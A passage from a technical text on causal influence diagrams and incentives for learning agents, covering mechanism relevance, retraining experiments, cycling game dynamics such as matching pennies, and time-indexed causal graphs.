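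Leaving out the model's effect on the data can lead retraining to the worst model available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem in which the data are $z=\varepsilon\theta$ and the loss is $-\beta\theta z+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$. Each round of retraining multiplies $\theta$ by $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so with $\beta=\gamma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.75$ it shrinks to the stable point at zero. When the loss includes the effect of $\theta$ on the data, it equals $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is highest at zero.

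## Deriving criteria from the quantities a learner responds to

Short-sighted and far-sighted learners can need different graph tests for the same environment, so an exact test has to use information about the learner. Hammond and colleagues published the most general method for building such tests. It lists the probabilities that an agent's choice depends on, then uses d-separation to find the parts of the environment that can change those probabilities. Hammond and colleagues worked it out for players who optimise, and the applications to learners below are new.

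### Mechanisms and rationality relations

As in *Discovering Agents*, each variable $V$ has a *mechanism node* $\tilde V$ with an arrow to $V$. For a chance or utility node, $\tilde V$ holds the probabilities of $V$ given its parents. For a decision, $\tilde D$ holds the decision rule, the policy the agent uses there. Arrows between mechanisms run only into decision rules, because agents choose their rules in response to the other mechanisms. In the job-market game, for example, the worker's rule depends on the firm's hiring rule but, once the hiring rule is fixed, not on the firm's payoffs.

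A *rationality relation* $r_D$ takes a setting of the other mechanisms and returns the set of decision rules the agent might adopt. The set always has at least one member, and it can have several because rules can tie. Under *best response*, $r_D$ returns every rule that maximises the agent's expected utility. But the agent need not be rational. Hammond and colleagues mention agents who settle for a rule within some $\epsilon$ of the best, choose at random, or minimise their own utility. A learning rule could therefore take the place of $r_D$.

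The mechanism $\tilde V$ is *relevant* to $\tilde D$ if changing $\tilde V$ alone can change the agent's set of rules:

$$r_D(m)\neq r_D(m')\quad\text{for some settings } m, m' \text{ that differ only in } \tilde V.$$

### From probabilities to a graph test

The recipe has three steps.

1. Find a set of probabilities $\mathcal{Q}_D$ that determines which rules $r_D$ returns, and leave out any that it doesn't need. Each has the form $P(x\mid y)$ and is called a *query*.
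2. Draw the diagram with a mechanism node for every variable, but with no arrows between mechanisms.
3. Mark $\tilde V$ as relevant if, for at least one query $P(x\mid y)$, it is d-connected to $X$ given $Y$.

The last step relies on a 1990 theorem by Geiger, Verma and Pearl: changing the probabilities of $V$ can change the answer to a query exactly when this connection exists.

Hammond and colleagues work through two relations. A *subgame-perfect* player makes a best decision in every context that could arise, including contexts that the other players' current policies never produce. Such a player only needs to know how utility depends on the decision in each context:

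$$\mathcal{Q}^{\text{sub}}_D=\{P(\mathbf{u}^D\mid d,\mathrm{pa}^D)\}.$$

A best-responding player maximises expected utility as a whole, so decisions in contexts that never occur don't count. The set of best responses therefore also depends on the distribution of the observations:

$$\mathcal{Q}^{\text{best}}_D=\{P(\mathbf{u}^D\mid d,\mathrm{pa}^D),\;P(\mathrm{pa}^D)\}.$$

Their Proposition 3 turns the second set into a sound and complete test. If the decision has some utility of the agent's downstream, $\tilde V$ is relevant under best response if and only if

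$$\tilde V\not\perp \mathbf{U}^D\mid \mathrm{Pa}^D\cup\{D\}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \tilde V\not\perp \mathrm{Pa}^D.$$

In the grade diagram, the subgame-perfect test marks only the mechanisms of education, grade and accuracy. Knowing the applicant's school blocks the paths from race and from the school's own mechanism, and gender leads only to the prediction. A predictor that makes the best guess for each school remains optimal when more applicants come from one of them. The best-response test also marks the mechanisms of race, gender and high school, because all three affect the distribution of the predictor's inputs.

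The proof of Proposition 3 shows that the basis for that addition is narrow. Suppose an observation $Z$ always equals 1 and utility equals the decision. The rule "choose 0 when $Z=0$, otherwise choose 1" is a best response, because $Z=0$ never happens. If $Z$ is sometimes 0, the rule is no longer a best response, so the set of best responses has changed. The input distribution matters to an optimal player only because it determines which contexts can occur, and how often each possible context occurs is irrelevant.

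Soundness follows directly from the recipe, since a mechanism that can't change any query can't change the choice. Completeness is harder to prove because a query can change while the choice stays the same. The proof therefore requires models in which changing the mechanism leads to a different set of rules. Hammond and colleagues constructed such models for best response, and each new relation needs its own models.

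### Putting a learner into the recipe

Consider again the learner that sees only a record of each independent training episode. Under the policy $\pi_t$, a record has probability

$$P(\mathrm{pa}^D)\;\pi_t(d\mid\mathrm{pa}^D)\;P(\mathbf{u}\mid d,\mathrm{pa}^D).$$

The learner determines the middle factor, and the environment determines the other two. Those two are the same queries as for best response, except that $\mathbf{u}$ now covers every utility in the record, not just those downstream of the decision. By the argument used for the repaired value of control test, a mechanism that can't change either of these two factors is irrelevant to the policy at every time, whatever the algorithm does with its records.

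When the diagram has one decision and at least one utility node downstream of it, the two d-connection conditions reduce to the condition that the unreduced diagram has a directed path from $V$ to a utility node.

1. The condition on the observations involves no conditioning. It holds exactly when $V$ is an observation or has a directed path to one, and any such path continues through the decision to a utility node.
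2. Suppose $V$ is not an observation and has no path to one. Then no descendant of $V$ is a known variable, so any collider that a path from $\tilde V$ runs into stays shut. An open path to utility must follow the arrows all the way.
3. Conversely, a directed path from $V$ to utility either passes through an observation, which meets the condition on the observations, or avoids both the observations and the decision, which meets the condition on utility.

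This is the same condition as in the repaired test.

The completeness argument assumes softmax gradient flow from equal probabilities and a utility downstream of the decision. If $V$ has a path to an observation, the coin example is enough, because a fair coin and a biased one lead to different policies at every $t>0$. If $V$ has no such path and doesn't descend from the decision, we can copy $V$ and the decision along directed paths to the point where the paths meet, and set utility to 1 when the copies match. Changing $V$ from always 1 to always 0 then reverses which decision training favours. If $V$ has no such path but does descend from the decision, we can have it copy the decision in one model and invert it in the other, which also reverses which decision training favours.

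Utilities that aren't downstream of the decision cancel out of an exact gradient, so a learner that follows the exact gradient doesn't respond to them. A learner that uses sampled updates can respond, because these utilities don't cancel out of each update. Basic REINFORCE, for example, multiplies each update by the reward received, so adding 1 to every reward changes the individual updates but not their average.

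Best response and unfinished gradient training lead to nearly the same graph test, but for different reasons. Any change in how common a context is affects a learner, while an optimal player is affected only when the change makes the context possible or impossible. Other learners need fewer queries, as the table shows for the grade diagram. In the table, "all six" means race, gender, high school, education, grade and accuracy.

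| Player or learner | Probabilities that determine its policy | Relevant mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Subgame-perfect player | utility given decision and inputs | education, grade, accuracy |
| Best-responding player | the same, and the distribution of inputs | all six |
| Softmax gradient ascent, stopped early | the same, and the distribution of inputs | all six |
| Softmax gradient ascent, in the limit | utility given decision and inputs | education, grade, accuracy |
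| Multiplication rule, at any time | utility given decision and inputs | education, grade, accuracy |

The last two rows assume that every context keeps a positive probability. The limit row also assumes that each context has a unique best decision and that the policy has separate scores for each context. A linear predictor that can't be right in every context has to trade errors in some contexts against errors in others, so the context frequencies can matter even in the limit.

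The recipe also handles learners that optimise for a different process from the one they act in. For the robot with crossed wires, black-box search compares commands, so it depends on the probability of reward given the command and the state. The wiring's mechanism can change that probability through the executed action. In the limit, Q-learning depends instead on the probability of reward given the *executed* action and the state. Conditioning on the executed action blocks the path from the wiring to the reward. It also opens a path back through the command, but that path leads only to the state, and conditioning on the state blocks it.

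The wiring is thus relevant to black-box search but not to Q-learning in the limit, which agrees with Langlois and Everitt's results. Before Q-learning converges, the wiring does matter, because it affects how often the robot executes each action. The test uses the true diagram rather than a substitute and changes only the queries.

### Starts, seeds and histories

The policy that training started from needs its own node, with an arrow into $\tilde D$, because a rationality relation has no input for it. Letting $r_D$ return every policy that some start leads to would hide all dependence on the environment for softmax gradient flow. The scores change at a bounded rate, so one can run the flow backwards from any finite scores to finite starting scores. The policies reachable after any finite time are therefore exactly those that give every decision a nonzero probability. This set is the same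 in every model, so no mechanism counts as relevant under the definition, even though individual runs depend on the environment.

Random seeds cause a similar problem. A predictor that copies the grade on one randomly chosen past record predicts either "high" or "low", whether 60% or 80% of past grades were high. The set of possible predictors is the same in both cases, and only their probabilities differ. The seed therefore also needs a node, or the relation must return a probability distribution instead of a set.

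A relation also takes only a single setting of the mechanisms as input, even if we define a separate relation for each training time, whereas a policy depends on the mechanisms' whole history. Suppose the irrelevant coin lands on 1 nine times in ten until $t=10$, and one time in ten from then until $t=20$. The policy at $t=20$ is the same as if the coin had been fair throughout, and it ignores the coin. If the coin had landed on 1 one time in ten from the start, its bias at $t=20$ would be the same, but the policy would choose the better decision with probability 0.62 after a 1 and 0.93 after a 0.

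*Discovering Agents* shows how a static diagram can be derived from a process that unfolds over time. It starts with two rounds of a bandit learner, in which the second policy depends on the first action and its reward. It then removes the first action and reward from the diagram, keeping the dependence that ran through them, and merges the two policies into one node and the two reward mechanisms into another. Observing the merged policy node means observing the later policy, while intervening on it means setting both. Merging is harmless once learning has converged, but it discards the order of events, which affects the result of a finite training run.

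Hammond and colleagues recognise this limit. For questions about the details of machine learning, they recommend *settable systems*, an older framework that represents the algorithm explicitly. They also list optimisation and changing environments among the possible extensions of their own framework.

Learners whose policies cycle together pose a further difficulty, because one relation per decision can't describe both the cycle and what happens when somebody fixes one learner's policy. Relations can encode any set of joint policies, as Hammond and colleagues point out, so they can encode a cycle by mapping one learner's policy to the policies that accompany it somewhere on the cycle. But such relations give wrong predictions about retraining. In *matching pennies*, the first player wins if two coins show the same side and the second wins if they differ. Suppose two learners circle around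 even odds, and somebody then fixes the second player at 70% heads. The first learner will learn to show heads every time, which may happen nowhere on the cycle. A best-response relation predicts this correctly, but its only joint outcome is even odds for both players, which the cycling learners never reach.

### Dependence is not yet an incentive

Relevance concerns retrained interventions on a variable's *mechanism*, while a response incentive concerns frozen interventions on its *value*. Either can occur without the other. In the grade diagram, high school has a response incentive, but its mechanism is irrelevant to a subgame-perfect predictor because the predictor's rule for each school doesn't depend on how many applicants come from it. The mechanism of education is relevant because it affects which grade to expect from each school, but education has neither a response incentive nor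 an instrumental control incentive.

Value of control is closer to relevance, since it also involves retraining, but it requires an intervention that raises utility. If the irrelevant coin already lands on 1 every time, making it fair would change an unfinished learner's policy and lower its utility. The coin's mechanism is therefore relevant to the policy, but no intervention on it raises utility. A criterion for value of control has to compare utilities as well as policies.

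*Discovering Agents* tests whether a system influences something in a goal-directed way by asking whether the system would adapt its policy if its influence worked differently. Such adaptation may be necessary for goal-directed influence, but the performative prediction example shows that it isn't sufficient, since retraining there adapts to the feedback without optimising it.

Designers can remove an unwanted dependence by cutting the recipe's paths, which Mishra and colleagues call *reachability paths*. They show that an intervention removes the dependence of $\tilde D$ on $\tilde V$ if it cuts every such path between them. In the job-market game, for example, sending every worker to university makes the firm's best rule independent of the worker's policy. Mishra and colleagues also measure how robust a dependence is by the smallest set of variables on which one would have to intervene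 to remove it.

An intervention can also create new paths. Deleting the arrow from high school to the predicted grade removes the variable that stood between race and the grade, so the mechanism of race becomes relevant even to a subgame-perfect predictor. This is how an intervention on race changed the retrained predictor in the earlier fairness example, and a diagram with mechanism nodes shows it.

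### Finding dependence by retraining

The recipe predicts dependence from a known diagram, while *Discovering Agents* describes an experiment to detect it. To find out whether $\tilde D$ depends on $\tilde V$, the experimenter holds every other mechanism fixed, trains the system under two settings of $\tilde V$ until learning converges, and compares the resulting policies over many episodes. If the policies differ in any such comparison, there is an arrow from $\tilde V$ to $\tilde D$. Each setting applies to every episode, so the learner can adapt to it. By this standard, the training process is an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't, because it no longer adapts.

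In the paper's example, a mouse chooses to go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time by choosing right and 30% by choosing left. If the mouse slips more than half the time, left becomes the better choice and the trained mouse switches. This switch reveals an arrow from the slipping mechanism to the mouse's rule.

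Further interventions distinguish what the agent values from what is useful to it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means. The mouse would still adapt to the mechanism that determines whether it gets cheese, provided its choice makes a difference. The paper labels variables like whether the mouse gets cheese as utilities, and the variables whose mechanisms adapt to them as decisions.

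The step that finds the arrows follows directly from the definition of a causal arrow and doesn't assume that the agent is any good at its task. It does require a unique outcome for every setting of the mechanisms, which the paper assumes even when mechanisms depend on each other in a loop. The guarantee that the labels are correct needs stronger assumptions. The most important ones for a learner are that:

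- agents choose optimally in every decision context, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms
- agents break ties by a fixed order of preference over decision rules
- the experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents.

Under all the paper's assumptions, the experiment finds an arrow into a decision rule exactly when the subgame-perfect test gives "yes". With real training, the experiment can find extra arrows or miss expected ones. If the university stops training its grade predictor at $t=40$, changing the applicant pool from half women to all women raises the probability of the better prediction for women from 0.755 to 0.865. The experiment would therefore find an arrow from the mechanism of gender that the theorem rules out. The paper also draws an arrow from the mechanism that overrides an agent's actions to its decision rule, because an optimal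 agent would take the overrides into account. An experimenter who retrained a Q-learner to convergence under different overrides would not find that arrow, as long as every action was still executed from time to time.

Stopping training early can also make a dependence easier to detect. If the mouse ends up on its chosen side with probability 0.6 instead of 0.75, right is still the better choice, so an optimal mouse behaves the same under both settings. It switches only when slipping is more likely than not. But a softmax learner that starts with even odds chooses right with probability 0.72 at $t=10$ under the original setting and 0.60 under the new one. A single changed policy is enough to establish an arrow, but ruling one out requires checking every combination of settings for the other mechanisms. No finite number of training runs can do this when those settings are continuous probabilities.

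## Limit sets when learning does not settle

The mouse experiment compares the final policies of two training runs, so both runs have to settle. They normally do when a single learner faces a fixed task. Training may never settle when several learners adapt to one another, or when a single learner changes its own data. The policies can then cycle forever, so an incentive may be present in some limit policies and absent from others. The facts about game dynamics below come from the works cited, while the conclusions about incentives are new.

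### One learner and one limit policy

The limit set of a softmax learner with exact gradients is a single policy when every context on support has a unique best decision. All the learner's limit policies are optimal by Mei and colleagues' theorem, so they make the same decisions on support. They also agree in the other contexts, because the learner's scores there never change.

Gradient flow can't cycle, because it raises the objective whenever it moves and so never returns to a policy it has left. It can still fail to settle if the objective has a ring of equally good points, which it may spiral toward forever. Łojasiewicz proved that this can't happen when the parameters stay bounded and the objective is analytic (equal to its power series near every point).

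Feedback through data removes this protection, because retraining need not improve any fixed objective. Suppose an app predicts traffic jams on a main road ($X=1$) and a side road ($X=-1$) with probability $\tfrac12+\theta X$. Drivers avoid the road it warns about, so the true probability is $\tfrac12+(\mu-\theta)X$. This is the performative prediction example with feedback $\varepsilon=-1$, and each retraining replaces $\theta$ with $\mu-\theta$. If the roads are alike ($\mu=0$) and the app starts at $\theta=0.2$, it alternates between $0.2$ and $-0.2$ forever. It never reaches the stable model, $\theta=0$. If $\varepsilon$ were strictly between $-1$ and $1$, the oscillations would shrink to zero.

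### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, the first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that the first and second player show heads. Showing heads earns the first player $2y-1$ on average, and showing tails earns $1-2y$. The only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing policy alone, is $x=y=\tfrac12$.

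Under replicator dynamics, the log-odds on an action change at a rate equal to its payoff advantage:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{x}{1-x}=2(2y-1),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{y}{1-y}=-2(2x-1).$$

Multiplying by $x(1-x)$ and $y(1-y)$ gives the rates for $x$ and $y$ themselves, and then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\bigl[x(1-x)\bigr]=-2(2x-1)(2y-1),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\bigl[y(1-y)\bigr]=2(2x-1)(2y-1).$$

The two rates cancel, so the product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ stays constant. Its level curves are closed loops around the equilibrium, and each run follows one of them. For example, a run that starts at $(0.8,0.5)$, where the product is 0.04, passes through $(0.5,0.2)$, $(0.2,0.5)$ and $(0.5,0.8)$ and then returns to its starting point.

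Over a lap, the first player's log-odds return to their starting value, so $2y-1$ averages zero and $y$ averages $\tfrac12$. The same holds for $x$. The first player's payoff, $(2x-1)(2y-1)$, also averages zero because $x(1-x)$ returns to its starting value. The time averages of behaviour and payoff therefore equal their equilibrium values, although the run never comes near the equilibrium.

Other zero-sum games behave similarly. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, note that under the replicator, the KL divergence between the players' policies and any equilibrium in which both players use all their actions stays constant. In matching pennies this divergence is $-\tfrac12\log[16\,x(1-x)\,y(1-y)]$. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves that for a wide family of learning rules in such games, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to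 its starting point infinitely often. The starting policies then belong to their own limit set, so training never permanently removes their flaws.

Real algorithms take steps of finite size, which can carry them off these loops. In log-odds coordinates, each step of the multiplicative weights algorithm, the discrete version of the replicator, moves along a tangent to the current loop. The loops are convex in these coordinates, so the step lands outside. From $(0.8,0.5)$, one step of size 0.1 lowers the product from 0.04 to 0.03986. The run spirals outward until each player spends long stretches nearly certain of its action.

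### Every policy, some policy or the average policy

In this game's influence diagram, both decisions have arrows to a variable that records whether the coins match, and that variable determines both utilities. Influence through the match matters to the first player exactly when $y\neq\tfrac12$. If $y=\tfrac12$, heads and tails both earn zero. Otherwise they earn different amounts, so at least one of them earns more or less than the current policy.

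At the equilibrium, the first player is indifferent and the match has no instrumental control incentive. On a loop, however, the first player strictly prefers one action at all but two moments per lap. Whether the match has the incentive therefore depends on which limit policies the definition uses. The traffic app gives two further patterns. In one, the main road is naturally busier ($\mu=0.2$), and an app that starts at $\theta=0$ alternates between 0 and 0.2.

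| System and incentive | Every limit policy | Some limit policy | Average policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies: influence through the match matters to the first player | no | yes | no |
| Traffic app, roads alike: the forecast responds to which road it is | yes | yes | no |
| Traffic app, main road busier: the forecast responds to which road it is | no | yes | yes |

The average is a poor guide in all three rows because none of these systems ever uses its average policy. The first "no" under "every" is due to two instants per lap, so for a cycling learner, the share of time the incentive is present is more informative.

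The average may also differ from the equilibrium, or fail to exist. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) rescales the payoffs of matching pennies periodically. Average payoffs still go to zero, but average behaviour does not approach $\tfrac12$. If a factor $s(t)$ multiplies the payoffs, the log-odds equation implies that $s(t)(2y-1)$ averages zero, but $2y-1$ alone need not. In a three-action game due to Shapley, players cycle through six action pairs and stay longer at each on every lap, so the running average keeps moving.

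Cycling also makes the response test fail in a new way. Suppose the first player sees a fair coin unrelated to the game, and its log-odds of playing heads start at 1 after one side of the coin and at $-1$ after the other. The second player doesn't see the coin, so both log-odds change at the same rate and stay 2 apart. A similar conserved quantity keeps the run on a loop. Every limit policy therefore responds to the coin, although the graph test rules out a response. Each side of the coin keeps coming up, and the first player has a unique best action at almost every moment. Those conditions were enough for soundness with a single learner, but here the best action keeps changing before the gap between the two probabilities can close permanently.

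### Small errors and chain recurrence

A run's exact starting point determines which loop it follows, so a tiny error moves it to a neighbouring loop. *Chain recurrence*, which Charles Conley introduced in the 1970s, allows for such errors. A point is chain recurrent if, for every $\epsilon > 0$ and $T > 0$, a run from that point can return to it with the help of jumps smaller than $\epsilon$, each at least a time $T$ after the last. Points that can reach one another in this way form a *chain component*. By Conley's theorem, every run converges to the chain recurrent set.

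In matching pennies, every pair of policies is chain recurrent, because a chain can use arbitrarily small jumps to move from one loop to the next, inward to the equilibrium or outward to the edge, and back. Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*, point out that such a chain is indistinguishable from a true run on a computer with finite precision.

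The chain recurrent set is also more stable than the limit set. In matching pennies, replacing continuous time with finite steps moves the limit set from a loop to the edge of the square, but the chain recurrent set already contained both. *Perturbations of Set-Valued Dynamical Systems, with Applications to Game Theory* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin, 2012) proves more generally that small perturbations such as discretisation can't make the chain recurrent set suddenly larger.

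Defining incentives by a whole chain component makes the response test sound again for the irrelevant coin, at least under the "every" reading, because the component contains all policies, including those that ignore the coin. But for the same reason, the definition rules out every response incentive in that game, even an incentive to respond to something useful, so it is too coarse to help a designer much.

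### Dynamics instead of equilibria

Hammond and colleagues define incentives for games on the assumption that the players are in equilibrium. For learners, the counterpart of the earlier inclusion condition would require every limit point to be a Nash equilibrium. Matching pennies violates this condition under replicator dynamics, which raises the question of whether a better learning rule could satisfy it in every game.

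*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that no continuous learning dynamic converges to Nash equilibria in every game, if convergence means that the dynamic's chain recurrent set is exactly the set of Nash equilibria. The counterexample is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. The space of all policies has no hole, so a continuous flow can't carry every point in it onto the loop. For approximate equilibria, convergence fails on a set of games with positive volume. The theorem covers only deterministic rules without memory, so it doesn't apply to learners that use randomness or the history of play.

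The exact version relies on a *degenerate* game, one with coincidences among its payoffs that almost no game has. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, show that suitable dynamics exist in other games. The simplest moves straight toward one chosen equilibrium from every starting point, but computing the direction requires knowing the equilibrium. A fast way to compute the direction would give a line through the equilibrium, and they prove that searching a line for equilibria takes only polynomial time. We could then find equilibria quickly in general, which complexity theorists believe is impossible because it would imply P = PPAD, where PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium.

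They conjecture that the same holds for every dynamic that always reaches an equilibrium and whose steps are each fast to compute, even if it needs exponentially many steps. They prove a weaker result for dynamics that come with an easily computed measure of progress. They also show that the conjecture may be hard to settle, because someone who can only query the dynamic at chosen points may learn nothing useful about where its equilibria are.

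Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, proposed making the long-run behaviour of learning, rather than the equilibrium, the central object of study. The current version of the proposal treats a game as a map from a probability distribution over starting policies to a distribution over the *attractors* of the replicator, the smallest sets that draw in all nearby runs. Applied to incentives, this would replace a choice between "every" and "some" with a number. If 30% of random starts led to an attractor whose policies all respond to $X$, a designer could report that percentage.

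### The response graph

Attractors are hard to compute from the differential equations, but part of the answer comes from a simple graph. The nodes of a *response graph*, also called a preference graph, are the combinations of actions. An arrow joins two combinations that differ in one player's action, and points to the one that this player prefers. In matching pennies, writing the first player's action first, the arrows are

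$$HH\to HT\to TT\to TH\to HH.$$

A *sink component* is a set of nodes that can all reach one another, with no arrow leaving the set. Here all four nodes form a single sink component. If both players instead win by matching, $HH$ and $TT$ are separate sink components. With one player and no ties, the only sink component is the best action, which agrees with the single limit policy of a lone learner.

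Biggar and Shames prove that every attractor of the replicator contains at least one sink component, so a game has finitely many attractors. If the whole graph is a single component, as in matching pennies, every combination of policies is chain recurrent. They conjectured that sink components and attractors correspond one to one, which is true in two-player zero-sum games.

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, found counterexamples. One contains a part in which three players each choose 0 or 1, and everybody earns 1 if an odd number of them choose 1, and nothing otherwise. From 000, any one player gains by switching, but then nobody gains by switching again. The arrows therefore never lead from 000 to 111. But if all three choose 1 with the same probability $w$, the replicator gives

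$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w(1-w)(2w-1)^2,$$

which is never negative. The run rises from near 0 to $\tfrac12$, and the slightest push carries it on to 1. The full game places 000 and 111 in different sink components, yet any attractor that contains the first must also contain the second. In two-player games they give a sufficient condition for a sink component to define an attractor. It compares the sizes of payoff differences, which the arrows alone don't record.

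More is known about cycles. In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) give a fast test for whether a repeating sequence of action combinations attracts nearby runs. They first study players who always switch to the best response to past play. Each player's accumulated payoffs then change linearly between switches, so one lap of the cycle multiplies them by a fixed matrix. The cycle is stable if the matrix has a single largest eigenvalue, greater than 1, whose eigenvector belongs to a run that follows the cycle. They prove that the replicator dynamic has the same stable cycles. In matching pennies, the matrix leaves the payoffs unchanged, so neighbouring loops neither attract nor repel one another. In Shapley's game, the six-step cycle is stable. Any cycle that forms a sink component by itself is an attractor, whatever the exact payoffs.

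A stable cycle is almost as convenient for a designer as a single limit policy, because the designer can check an incentive at each step of the cycle. But in a three-player game due to Jordan, players can earn far more on the cycle than at the equilibrium, so a value of information computed from equilibria could be badly wrong for players who learn.

All of this requires the payoffs, because a response graph is drawn from one particular game. An influence diagram leaves the payoffs open. The diagram with arrows from both decisions to both utilities covers matching pennies, where learning cycles, and the coordination game, where it settles. A test on that diagram can therefore show only that cycling is possible, not whether it will happen. If one player's utility didn't depend on the other's decision, that player would face a fixed task, and the diagram would no longer cover matching pennies.

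Even when the payoffs are known, the sink components can be hard to compute. Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) show in *Swim till You Sink* that finding them takes nearly linear time if every payoff is listed. If the game is given in a compact form that states only which players affect which and how, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and so very probably intractable for large games.

### Undecidable runs and decidable graph tests

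For some games, no algorithm can decide in general whether learning will reach a given region of policies. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, built a two-player game in which replicator dynamics can carry out any computation. They took a system of polynomial equations known to simulate a universal computer and embedded it exactly in the replicator equations. A starting policy encodes a program and its input, and the run enters a certain region of policies if and only if the program halts with a given output. Predicting whether a run enters that region would therefore require deciding whether the program halts with that output, which no algorithm can do in general.

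Their upper bound on the number of actions in the game is $\binom{76}{18}+1$, about $10^{17}$, though they expect that far fewer would do. They stress that particular games may be perfectly predictable. They could simulate only computations of bounded length using multiplicative weights with finite steps, because the discretisation error grows with time, and they left the general case open.

Suppose the region consists of policies that respond to some variable. Then whether a learner in this game will ever respond to it may be undecidable, even for a designer who knows every payoff and the starting policy. This does not rule out graphical criteria for learners, even though the diagram contains even less information, because a graph test only has to determine whether *some* model of the diagram has the incentive, which is an easier problem. Similarly, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary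 program halts, but one short example is enough to show that some program in a given language does.

The number of actions is part of the model, not the diagram, so the giant game and matching pennies are both models of the same diagram with two decisions and two utilities. To prove that the diagram allows an incentive, one can use matching pennies and ignore the giant game. To prove that a diagram excludes an incentive, one must cover all models, including unpredictable ones, but without having to predict them. For example, the soundness proof for the repaired ancestor criterion for value of control holds wherever training leads. Applying the criterion only requires searching for a directed path, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

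Deciding whether some model has a given property can also be hard. For example, whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution is undecidable in general. Each proposed test for learners therefore needs its own proof.

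## Graphical rules for whole trajectories

Causal theory already has graphical theorems for systems that change over time, such as networks of genes or sequences of events. We can use them to determine when one process can depend on another, which is part of what a test for learners must do. The worked examples and conclusions about learners below are new unless a source is cited.

### Separation on a time-indexed graph

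The simplest approach gives every variable a separate node at each time step, as the training-run diagram does. Arrows never lead backwards in time, so the graph up to any step $t$ is an ordinary acyclic graph, and d-separated variables in it are independent. Aghamov, Baier and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Temporal Properties of Conditional Independence in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* for networks in which one template of arrows and probabilities generates every step after the first. The proof is only a few lines long because the result follows from the soundness of ordinary d-separation, and it requires no assumptions about the update rule.

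Completeness is harder to prove. The usual proof picks an open path, makes the variables along it depend on one another, and removes every other dependence. With a repeated template, removing the dependence along an arrow at one step also removes it at every later step, including steps where the path may use that arrow. Aghamov and colleagues therefore leave completeness open, though they expect it to fail only for a set of probabilities with zero volume.

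The traffic app from the previous section shows how a fixed rule can cancel a dependence. Each retraining replaces its parameter $\theta_t$ with $\mu-\theta_t$, where $\mu$ measures how much busier the main road naturally is. The time-indexed graph has two paths from $\mu$ to the second retrained model, $\mu\to\theta_2$ and $\mu\to\theta_1\to\theta_2$. Starting from $\theta_0=0$,

$$\theta_1=\mu,\qquad \theta_2=\mu-\theta_1=0.$$

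So $\mu$ is d-connected to $\theta_2$ but has no effect on it. If drivers react with strength $\varepsilon$ instead of $-1$, then $\theta_2=(1+\varepsilon)\mu$, which depends on $\mu$ unless $\varepsilon=-1$. The graph test is complete for this pair if $\varepsilon$ may take any value, and incomplete if $\varepsilon$ is fixed at $-1$.

For linear time series, such coincidences are provably rare. González-Pérez (2025), in *Causality for VARMA processes with instantaneous effects*, studies series in which each variable is a weighted sum of other variables, its own past and noise, with the same weights at every step. Separation implies independence if the series is stable, the noise terms are independent with finite variance, and there are no instantaneous cycles. If the noise is also Gaussian and the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability one independence also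 implies separation.

Both results concern a series in its stationary distribution, where its statistics no longer change over time. A training run that has just left its starting policy isn't in that state, and softmax scores that grow without limit never reach it.

Repetition makes the graph easier to analyse. Aghamov and colleagues show that if all arrows within the first step recur within every later step, the separations between variables in the same step stop changing after at most $n^2$ steps, where $n$ is the number of variables per step. The training-run diagram has five variables per episode, so these separations stop changing after at most 25 episodes. If the first step has arrows that never recur, the pattern of separations can instead repeat with a period exponential in $n$.

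Working with actual probabilities is much harder. Deciding whether two variables in a given model *ever* become independent is at least as hard as the Skolem problem, which is to determine whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever reaches zero. That problem had been open for nearly a century when the paper appeared.

### An error that learning removes

Suppose a thermometer has a constant bias $X$, and software learns a correction $\theta$ by comparing its output with accurate readings. The remaining error is

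$$Y=\theta+X.$$

Gradient flow on half the squared error changes the correction at the rate $\theta'=-Y$. At first $X$ and $\theta$ are both zero. At time 0 the bias jumps to 1 and stays there, so from then on $Y'=\theta'=-Y$, and

$$Y(t)=e^{-t},\qquad \theta(t)=e^{-t}-1.$$

The error is about 0.37 at $t=1$ and 0.007 at $t=5$. The bias affects the error at every finite time but not in the limit, where the correction has absorbed it completely. The trajectory and the limit therefore need different graphs:

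- during training: $X\to Y$, $\theta\to Y$ and $Y\to\theta$
- in the limit: $X\to\theta$, with no arrow from $X$ or $\theta$ to $Y$

The limit graph follows from the fact that the correction stops moving only when $Y=0$, which then forces $\theta=-X$.

The directed-path test on the first graph is sound at every finite time and in the limit, because a variable with no effect at any finite time has none in the limit. But it falsely indicates that $X$ affects the limiting error. Using the second graph avoids this false positive but is unsound before the limit. Theorem 16 and the older ancestor condition for value of control are related in the same way.

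The second graph also requires the bias to stay constant after it changes. If $X$ drifts upwards at a constant rate $c$, the equation becomes $Y'=c-Y$, and the error settles at $c$ instead of zero, so the learner continues to depend on the drift.

### Perfect adaptation

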